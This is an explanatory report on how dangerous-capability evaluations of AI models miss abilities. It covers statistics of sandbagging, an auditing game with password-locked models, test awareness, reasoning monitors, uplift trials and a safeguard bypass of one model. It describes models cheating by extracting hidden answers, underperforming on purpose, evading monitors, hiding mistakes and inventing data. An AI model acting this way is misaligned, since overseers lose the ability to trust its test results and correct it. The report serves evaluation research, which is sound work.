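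Harder tests also cost more to build. One testing company told Axios that a tougher cyber benchmark would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Testers also have a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because developers grant access to their models voluntarily.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that limited access leads to false negatives. Testers who can use only the commercial product may see its safeguards instead of the model's ability, and usage limits may leave them with too few results. The paper proposes three levels of access. The lowest, which lets testers send queries and read the answers, might suit a minor update. The highest, which lets them examine the model's internal workings and train it further, might suit a large jump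 in ability or a release that depends on the results. Deeper access makes leaks more harmful and takes up the developer's staff time, but Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries could manage both problems.

Refusals lower scores, but testers can at least count them. SecureBio reported that a pre-release OpenAI model scored 52% on a set of hard virology questions and refused none of them. If the model had refused a fifth of the questions, and those were as hard on average as the rest, it would have scored about 42%. A reader who knew the refusal rate could correct for it.

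Developers have more access than outsiders, but their tests can still go wrong. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* lists models that lacked crucial tools, gave up too early or put their answers in the wrong format. Scoring software can also fail. McFadyen and colleagues left out three of TerminalBench's 89 tasks because the scorer did not reliably return a result. Reading a sample of failed attempts should reveal many such faults.

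### When a test brings out too much

Testers can also get more from a model than any real attacker would. Suppose that in the opening example the testers get 60% and the best attackers only 40%. A test with 100 tasks would flag the model 98% of the time, and every flag would be a false alarm.

Cheating can inflate a score. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures gave an estimate of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

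METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting every cheat as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it did not do, although the ability to break into the test's files may be relevant to a cyber threshold. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

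Tasks can also have unintended shortcuts. On Naptime's other set of tasks, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55 when Glazunov and Brand removed one such shortcut.

A test can also be too generous if it tells the model whether each answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, larger budgets added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Even without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. Accepting any correct answer makes sense for exploits, which attackers can check quickly, but it overstates the danger when a novice has to choose among untested virus protocols.

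Further training can teach a model a skill it did not have. Redwood Research suggests that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appeared in its prompt. Success after such training therefore does not show that the model already had the skill. Testers can reduce this problem by training on one kind of task and testing on another. But the more the tasks differ, the less likely the training is to remove whatever was holding the model back in the test.

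The new skill makes the result a false alarm only if attackers could not do the same training. If the model's weights are open, attackers can do that training, so the trained model's score is the relevant one. If the model is available only through a service that does not allow training, the score overstates what users can do, unless someone steals the weights.

A large computing budget is harder to dismiss as unrealistic. In AISI's tests with Irregular, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which almost any attacker could afford. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets to show what both poorly funded and well-funded attackers might achieve.

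## What if the model hides its ability?

Better tools and larger token budgets bring out more of a model's ability only if the model is trying to succeed. A model that fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, can still fail when given 50 million tokens and a debugger. Most calculations of how many failed attempts are enough assume that each further failure adds evidence that the model lacks the ability, and sandbagging undermines that assumption.

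### Three reasons for a low score

A model that sandbags strategically underperforms to serve a goal. It might work out, for example, that a high score on a hacking test would lead its developer to restrict or retrain it, and so give wrong answers. A model can also underperform without any such reasoning because it was trained to. Someone who wanted to get a dangerous model past regulators could train it to do badly on their tests, and a well-meaning developer could do the same by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this could happen through a shallow attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, or through training that removes open refusals but leaves hidden ones.

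A plain refusal also lowers the score, though testers can see it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, well below the cut-off of 80%. OpenAI then counted all 16 refusals and cautious, incomplete answers as successes, which raised the score to 90%. That is an upper bound, but if Astra had done as well on those 16 questions as on the other 44, it would have scored 86%, still above the cut-off.

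Testers can overlook some refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that when Claude Fable 5's safeguards passed a prompt to an older model, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log. Testers who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal instead, which they could score as a failure.

### Why more attempts do not help

Let *h* be the probability that a dangerous model hides its ability throughout an evaluation, and assume that the testers never notice. If the model is not hiding, it succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*. The chance that a dangerous model fails all *n* attempts is then

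P(*n* failures | dangerous) = *h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

More attempts shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first unchanged. The evaluation's sensitivity therefore cannot exceed 1 − *h*, however many attempts the testers run. The table gives the miss rate for a model that succeeds 5% of the time when it tries.

| Attempts | Never hides | Hides with probability 1% | Hides with probability 10% |
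|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 1% | 10% |

With only ten attempts, bad luck causes most of the misses and sandbagging hardly matters. But if a dangerous model fails 100 attempts, and the chance that it would hide its ability was only 1% before testing, there is now a 63% chance that it is hiding and a 37% chance that the failures were bad luck.

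The possibility of hiding also limits how far a clean result can lower the odds of danger. A model without the ability always fails, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result can never fall below *h*. If *h* is 10%, a clean result can cut the odds at most tenfold, however many times the model fails. If the model were certain to be trying, 45 failures would be enough for a tenfold cut.

The attempts are no longer independent, because one decision by the model governs them all. But the usual correction for correlated trials does not fix the problem. The correlation between any two attempts is

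ρ = *hp* / [1 − (1 − *h*)*p*]

which is only about 0.005 when *h* is 10% and *p* is 5%. Dividing 1,000 attempts by the design effect leaves about 160, and that many independent attempts would miss the model less than 0.1% of the time. The true miss rate is 10%. Hiding is rare enough to add little to the average correlation, but when it happens it affects every attempt.

Sandbagging is so damaging because the model hides its ability on every attempt. Suppose it instead decided separately each time and hid its ability 90% of the time. Its success rate would fall from 5% to 0.5%, and testers who made 598 attempts would still have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

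Testers can also look for signs of hiding or try to undo it. If they succeed with probability *d*, the upper limit on sensitivity rises to 1 − *h*(1 − *d*). With *h* at 10%, methods that work 80% of the time would raise the limit from 90% to 98%. A second team running similar tests would add little, because the same hiding would cause both teams to miss the ability.

### An experiment in finding hidden ability

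Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, tested several detection methods in a game between two teams. A red team prepared five language models. Two, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The organisers could use the password to confirm that the ability was there. The other three models were harmless, though two had odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning.

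A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were holding back, and on which tasks. The tasks were reasoning puzzles, programming, hacking exercises, hard science questions and noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. The team could compare each model with a small model it knew to be harmless.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The team did not learn its first-phase results before starting the second. The table shows the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

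| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on many tasks | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Held back on hacking exercises only | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team's verdict counted as correct if it gave a sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or a harmless model at most 50%. It got one of the five models right at first, and two later. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its probabilities to meet these limits, but it also ranked the models poorly. After the first phase, it recommended deploying only Cedar.

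The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, because its mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. The harmless models raised much more suspicion. An AI agent that read transcripts for the team reported strong evidence of sandbagging in Baobab, partly because its accuracy of 49.9% was so close to 50%. Yew was a copy of the small reference model but looked larger, so the team distrusted it when it did worse than a larger model should. Testers could make the same mistake with a new commercial model, because they also expect it to beat its predecessor.

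Prompting did little better. The prompts ranged from worked examples to Bible verses, and they raised Cedar's scores less than they raised the scores of some harmless models. They raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 8 points, which led the team to flag Oak on those exercises. This was the team's only correct verdict of the phase.

The team also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. Cedar's probe scores were high across many tasks, more so than any other model's. The team would have made somewhat better predictions if it had relied on the probes, but it had reasons to distrust them. Harmless habits of wording could raise the scores. Maple also looked deceptive until the team later compared it with a broader sample of ordinary conversation. The probes for Oak failed a basic check of whether their scores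 rose when the team told the model to sandbag. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work that similarly found that probes perform differently from model to model and struggle to generalise across kinds of deception.

Training worked best. For each task it tried, the team trained the suspect model many times on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem correctly. One example should teach a model very little, so a large improvement suggests that it already had the ability. Cedar's scores rose sharply, roughly in proportion to how much it had been holding back, and ended above the level that its password unlocked. The team ran out of time to train any model on the hacking exercises, the only task on which Oak held back. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak gained about 35 points, although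 its password had unlocked only 13.

The same method also raised the scores of some harmless models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on some of the reasoning puzzles. Harmless models can also score below their best in ordinary tests, and showing them a good example recovers some of the difference. Noughts and crosses was a special case because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could score almost 100% by copying the moves in the example.

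A jump in the score therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But a developer deciding on safeguards can train every model this way and compare the new score with the threshold, without settling why the old one was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, but they still want better detection, partly because developers need to know whether their models are scheming and whether the training has removed the problem.

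This remedy depends on having a correct example of the right task. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its performance on the one where it held back, although Cedar also improved by 17 points on the hacking exercises after training on a science question. Training the models not to refuse improved neither. For open-ended research, nobody may be able to write an ideal example, so developers might have to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models can be trained to resist reinforcement learning meant to elicit their abilities, though monitors detected these models and training on example solutions recovered the ability.

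After the game, the researchers also tried adding random noise to the models' weights, which can disrupt whatever makes a model hold back. The best accuracy under noise averaged 1.09 times the normal level on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times where it was performing well. The difference was too small and inconsistent for this to be a reliable test of sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues warn that they cannot estimate an error rate from a single blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round. In the practice round, which used simpler models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. Catching one sandbagging model out of two is consistent with any sensitivity from about 1% to 99%.

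Real sandbagging may also look different from Cedar's and Oak's. They came from the same original model and had learned directly when to fail, so they didn't need to reason about it. A model that had to work out in writing whether to fail could be easier to catch. One that was protecting a goal might adapt to the testers' methods and be harder to unlock.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

To sandbag strategically, a model has to recognise the test, choose to do badly and make the failure convincing. Recognising the test is the easiest of these to measure, and it is now common. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage, and OpenAI published the results. In 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the lower of these two settings.

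The rate of test awareness depends heavily on how realistic the test is. OpenAI also replayed real coding tasks from its staff, with simulated tool responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these replays, and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. The figure was 0.76% in the original, real conversations, so models sometimes mistake real use for a test.

A model may recognise tests more often than it says so in writing. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models. Its internal activity also appeared to distinguish most evaluations from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour so far.

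How often a model notices it is being tested is not an estimate of *h*. OpenAI distinguishes "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, from "oversight gaming", which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that how well a model spots tests does not predict whether it acts on that awareness or how well it can control it.

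Even a model that did act on its awareness of being tested might do so inconsistently. Suppose it hid its ability in a random 41% of attempts. A 5% success rate would fall to about 3%, and 100 attempts would still have a 95% chance of including at least one success. A model that recognized the test in every attempt, whether or not it wrote this down, would be much more dangerous.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews this evidence. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open models' written statements that they were being tested had little effect on their benchmark results. Aranguri and Bloom found that such statements were associated with safer behaviour in several models and made one of them, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often. More refusals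 would lower a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities.

In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had mentioned being tested, so the models' written awareness of being tested does not explain the improvement. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days for its testing. Because Astra so often suspected a test, Apollo also concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

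Models can also pass tests they intend to fail. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which leading models underperformed after a prompt led them to expect that they would be shut down or have knowledge removed if they showed high ability. In the paper's own experiments, models wrote that they meant to sandbag on programming tasks but still produced correct code. The paper suggests that tests with strict, checkable outputs may therefore be more reliable than multiple-choice questions.

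Newer models may have closed that gap. OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on software tasks, and it did not. Astra did.

### Rare, or hard to see?

Searches for unprompted sandbagging in 2026 found very little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no instances. AISI gave Astra safety research to do at a simulated AI company and never saw it sabotage the work unprompted. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, invented missing data and searched for exposed access keys, but none that deliberately did badly on a capability test. Most of this concealment made the models look more successful than they were, which would lead to false alarms rather than misses. But it also shows that models sometimes mislead their overseers without being told to.

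Models' written reasoning also gives some support to the view that current sandbagging is rare or easy to notice. OpenAI instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to answer questions about dangerous knowledge wrongly and to avoid detection. A second model that checked the first model's reasoning for sandbagging caught nearly every case. Taylor and colleagues also think that today's models probably couldn't reliably sandbag without being detected unless they were specifically trained to, though they offer no strong assurance of this.

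Astra weakens this argument. Under the same instructions, the monitor caught Astra's sandbagging on fewer than 11% of the questions where it occurred, and never on the software tasks. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch Astra reliably if Astra tried to sandbag covertly. According to the news site Forkast, researchers Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams publicly expressed deep concern about how much harder Astra is to monitor. Anthropic reports a similar trend in Mythos 5.1, which is among the best models it has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

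OpenAI's experiment tested whether Astra could sandbag, not whether it would choose to, because OpenAI told it to. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on the same questions and mentioned the monitor, but didn't ask it to hide the sandbagging, the monitor caught about as much as before. In a hacking test, however, just mentioning a monitor made Astra write far less reasoning, and the monitor caught fewer of its attacks.

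Astra also seems limited in what it can hide. When OpenAI asked it to secretly solve hard mathematics problems while working on something else, a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. Sandbagging that required long reasoning would probably leave traces, but a decision to get a quiz question wrong might not.

Astra's scores would not have revealed the sandbagging either. When OpenAI told it to sandbag, its accuracy on the dangerous-knowledge questions fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, which still looks like an honest effort. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes a check that psychologists use on patients who may be faking an impairment. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right by guessing, and would score 10 or lower only about once in 7,000 tests. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is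 avoiding them. The check would not catch a model that sandbags down to 68.9%, because that score is far above chance. When the researchers told small models to underperform, the models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers.

A monitor that catches only a tenth of sandbagged answers might still expose a model that sandbags on many questions. Astra's drop in accuracy corresponds to about 64 of the 400 questions, so such a monitor would flag about six of them. But if it also wrongly flagged 2% of honest answers, testers would see about 13 flags in total, compared with eight for a model that was not sandbagging, and could easily mistake one model for the other.

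A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if it would usually have caught a model hiding its ability. Suppose testers start with a 5% chance that a model is hiding a dangerous ability, and their monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor finds nothing, that chance falls to about 0.5% if the monitor would catch 90% of such models, but only to about 4.5% if it would catch 10%.

By that standard, the absence of written plans to sandbag is stronger evidence against sandbagging in GPT-5.6 Sol than in Astra, provided someone looked specifically for sandbagging. The first layer of OpenAI's general monitoring system, which checks for many kinds of misbehaviour, caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the dangerous-knowledge questions, even when OpenAI had not asked the models to hide it. If a dangerous model had a 5% chance of hiding its ability, the capability tests of a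 developer relying on a monitor like that would still have a sensitivity of at most about 95%.

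## How often do current evaluations miss a dangerous capability?

No developer or government institute appears to have published a measured sensitivity for a dangerous-capability evaluation, meaning the share of known dangerous models that it catches. Companies publish scores and, less often, the number of attempts behind them. The game in which a blue team hunted for sandbagging models came close to measuring this, but each round had only two such models. Any estimate of the real miss rate therefore relies on indirect evidence and a good deal of judgement, although developers could measure it if they chose to.

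### How to measure it

The maker of a disease test tries it on blood from patients known to have the disease. An AI developer could do the same with positive controls, which are models known to have the dangerous capability. The developer would mix these with models known to lack the capability and give them all to its usual testers, with the usual deadline and computing budget, without saying which is which. The people who decide on safeguards would also have to judge the results blind. The share of positive controls flagged is an estimate of sensitivity, and the share of the other models flagged is an estimate of the false alarm rate.

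Each model counts as one trial, however many attempts the testers make with it. If an evaluation catches all 10 models known to have a dangerous capability, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 26%. To show 99% sensitivity with 95% confidence, it must catch 299 such models without a miss.

| Sensitivity to show with 95% confidence | Positives needed if none slips through | Positives needed if one slips through |
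|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same problem for software that scans transcripts for rule violations. Only labelled positives help to estimate sensitivity, and when violations are rare, finding enough of them may be the main difficulty. At the rate of 25 positive cases a year in the earlier example, collecting 299 would take about 12 years. Positives from closely related models also provide less information than independent ones. If 30 positives come from six families of five models, and misses within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the 30 provide about as much information as ten independent positives.

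Even ten positives would be worth testing. They are too few to establish that an evaluation has high sensitivity, but an evaluation with a sensitivity of 65% would miss at least one of them about 99% of the time.

Claude Mythos 5 is a rough, accidental positive control. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known biological and chemical weapons. In June 2026, it reported four automated results relevant to that threshold. Mythos 5 passed the mark for "notable" performance on two of them, a virology quiz and one of two long virology tasks. On the other long task it scored 0.77, just short of the 0.80 mark, although two earlier models had passed. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps that earn points. In the fourth test, a model must design DNA that gets past gene-synthesis companies' screening. Mythos 5 succeeded for 2 of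 10 pathogens, and the lowest level of concern required all 10.

A developer that acted on any one of these results would have caught Mythos 5, but one that required all four would have missed it. Mythos 5 is only a rough control because Anthropic isn't certain that the model is over the threshold.

### Why the choice of positives matters

Developers could deliberately create models that have a dangerous capability, for example by training a weaker model on a dangerous task. Such a model may be too easy to detect. If its training resembled the test, it will show the capability at the first prompt, and developers may have trained it well past the danger threshold.

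Models built to have a dangerous capability, so that testers can try to find it, can also be too hard to catch. A model that shows its ability only when given a password, like those in the sandbagging game, may not show it in response to prompts that would easily bring out the same ability in an ordinary model. A developer that used only such models would learn how well its testers find deliberate concealment, which may be rare.

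Builders can also build only the dangers they have thought of, so testing on built positives doesn't measure whether the evaluation includes the right pathway to harm. If testers catch 80% of built positives but the evaluation covers only 90% of real dangers, its sensitivity is 80% of 90%, or 72%.

Natural positives, meaning models that acquired a dangerous ability in ordinary training, avoid this problem but are a biased sample, because people know only about the ones that testing or use has revealed. Suppose that 100 models are dangerous, an evaluation catches 70, and outsiders later expose 10 of the other 30. The developer knows of 80 positives and calculates a sensitivity of 88%, when the true figure is 70%. Models that everyone agrees are dangerous are also likely to be far over the threshold, where they are easiest to catch.

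A useful study would include both kinds and report them separately, along with how far each model was above the threshold.

### What outside reviewers found

Even without positive controls, outsiders can check whether a company's results support its conclusion. The 2025 review *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* found that they usually don't. For example, OpenAI reported that its model o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and that its models were "on the cusp" of the High threshold. It did not explain why these results put o3 below that threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological abilities after reporting six multiple-choice tests with no human comparison.

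A poorly explained verdict can still be right, so the review is better evidence that readers can't detect misses than that misses are common. Its author chose the examples of poor elicitation by hand because too little information was public for a systematic check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, found no model report that met all its criteria, according to a later paper from Amazon researchers.

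The review also contains a rare case of two evaluators testing the same model. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it, and had previously scored 0.51 when METR did. Anthropic's score for the next model, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24, so the difference between evaluators was about ten times the difference between models. If the threshold had been 0.4, only METR's test would have flagged Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and neither score shows that Sonnet 3.6 was dangerous.

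The score on Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Changing the scoring rule could therefore have changed the company's verdict.

With enough such comparisons, evaluators could estimate how many dangerous models they both miss. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations they cannot count directly. Suppose team A flags 20 dangerous models and team B flags 15, with 12 on both lists. Team A caught 12 of B's 15, so its estimated sensitivity is 80%. If A's 20 models are 80% of the total, there are 25 dangerous models, and both teams missed two. This estimate assumes that the teams miss models independently. If they also missed another five because of a shared blind spot, there would be 30 dangerous models and A's real sensitivity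 would be 67%.

### How much a trial with people can miss

Uplift trials are the most realistic test of whether a model helps a novice. Researchers can calculate one part of their sensitivity, statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Most published trials have low power.

The laboratory trial with 153 participants is the best documented. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave novices eight weeks to work through tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI models, 4 of 77 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that interval, AI would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about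 17%.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and so few people finished that the trial had about a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success and a 27% chance of missing a tripling. By a standard approximation, a 95% chance of detecting a doubling would take about 550 people in each group, seven times as many as the trial had.

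Partial progress was more informative than completion. At 21 of 22 intermediate steps, the share of participants who got that far was higher in the AI group. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This evidence suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for models from mid-2025 and novices with four hours of AI training.

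Novices gained far more on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The trial was only partly randomised, because ten participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order. It detected the effect clearly, but it may have underestimated what a skilled user could do, because the AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did with AI help.

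The largest of these trials had 527 participants and a demanding rule for what counted as uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an unreleased Amazon model helped people plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Each field had three groups of 35 to 49 people. One group planned without the model, another planned with it, and the third planned without it and then used it to revise. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

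The researchers confirmed uplift only if some measure of plan quality improved both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Each improvement had to be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a follow-up test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

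The rule caught the danger in that case, but it is likely to miss improvements near the threshold. Suppose the true improvement is exactly 10% of the scale in both comparisons. Random error will put each observed improvement below 10% about half the time, so a given measure will reach 10% in both comparisons at most half the time, and perhaps only a quarter. Checking many measures gives the model more chances to trigger the rule, though the correction partly offsets this. In at least one field, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. An attacker needs only one way of using the model that works, so requiring improvement in both comparisons can hide a real danger.

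*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* instead gives priority to avoiding misses, because a miss is worse than a false alarm. It therefore recommends lenient corrections and reporting the uncorrected results as well.

The trials that companies run before a release are usually much smaller. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. If each chemist were scored only as succeeding or failing, an exact one-sided test at the 5% level would detect uplift only if at least six of the seven succeeded and none of the three did. A model that raised the chance of success from zero to 50% would produce that result only about 6% of the time. Anthropic instead used experts' grades, which give more information than a pass-or-fail count, and did report significant uplift.

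In another exercise, three pairs led by general biologists and three led by plant disease specialists used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the general pairs beat all three specialist pairs, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model could make up for missing expertise. If all the pairs were equally good, general pairs would take the top two places 20% of the time. The result is consistent with equal ability, but three pairs per group are too few to rule out a substantial advantage for specialists.

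Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked biologists to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, 10 had Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 had Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, and the threshold for notable ability was fewer than 1.8. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6, more than the 5.6 averaged by an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5. The earlier group had four days instead of three, so differences in how the trials ran may have affected the results as much as differences between the models.

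*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot, suggests that at least 100 people with AI might be a reasonable start for detecting uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But at that rate, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including even one person who shows uplift.

Larger samples do not fix every problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people in the control group may use commercial AI tools after hours, which would narrow the difference between the groups. METR (2026) warns that trials may also underestimate real danger because participants are slow to learn how to use the models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four people over a year to prepare and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way.

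A trial's miss rate differs from that of the whole evaluation because developers also use automated tests and expert red-teaming. But when a model already scores at expert level on quizzes, its developer often has little besides the trial to support a claim that the model is safe.

### What the Fable 5 case shows

Perhaps the most direct way to count misses is to count discoveries made after release. Claude Fable 5, the most prominent case of 2026, does not belong in that count.

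Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with the less restricted Mythos 5. Within days, Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards, and it identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. On 12 June, the US government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to either model, and Anthropic shut off both for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

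The Trump administration and Anthropic disagree about what the researchers found. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials were concerned that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow bypass that exposed only routine defensive work. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. By Anthropic's account, government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

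On either account, this was a miss in safeguard testing. Anthropic's capability evaluation had already shown that the underlying model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, which was why the company had built the safeguards. How serious the safeguard failure was depends on whose account is right. Anthropic's is more detailed, but the company had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

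The case does show how quickly outsiders can find something that testers missed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company, two governments' testers and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. According to the company, hundreds of millions of people had received the model. If one in 10,000 of 100 million users spends an hour looking for a way round the safeguards, the total is 10,000 hours.

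### Why discoveries after release undercount misses

The public learns of a missed capability only if someone looks for it, finds it, recognises how serious it is and reports it publicly. A criminal who finds one has a strong reason to keep it secret. Honest researchers are more willing to publish a software exploit than a working method for making a virus, which few of them could lawfully test. Safeguards that a developer added for other reasons can also hide the capability.

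Models also go out of use quickly. If outsiders have a 10% chance each month of exposing an ability that testing missed, and attention moves to a new model after six months, they will expose about 47% of misses. When someone does find an ability late, the developer may credit new tools or a newer version and never record the earlier result as a miss.

The absence of publicly known misses is therefore weak evidence of high sensitivity. Suppose evaluations have a 65% chance of catching each of 25 dangerous capabilities, and outsiders have a 10% chance of publicly exposing each miss. Evaluations would miss about nine on average, and there is a 41% chance that the public would hear of none. Some public discoveries, however, inflate the count of misses because they concern safeguards, as with Fable 5, or abilities below the threshold.

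### A rough estimate

We can use the four links introduced at the start to turn this evidence into an estimate of the miss rate. An evaluation catches a positive case if it tests the right pathway, brings out the ability, runs enough trials to show it, and leads someone to act. Nobody has measured the probability of any of these links, so the values below are illustrative judgements for a well-resourced developer.

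| Link, given the earlier ones | Low | Middle | High | Sensitivity if only this link varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 54% to 71% |
| Elicited | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 41% to 77% |
| Shown | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 55% to 68% |
| Acted on | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 58% to 68% |
| **All four together** | **26%** | **65%** | **91%** | |

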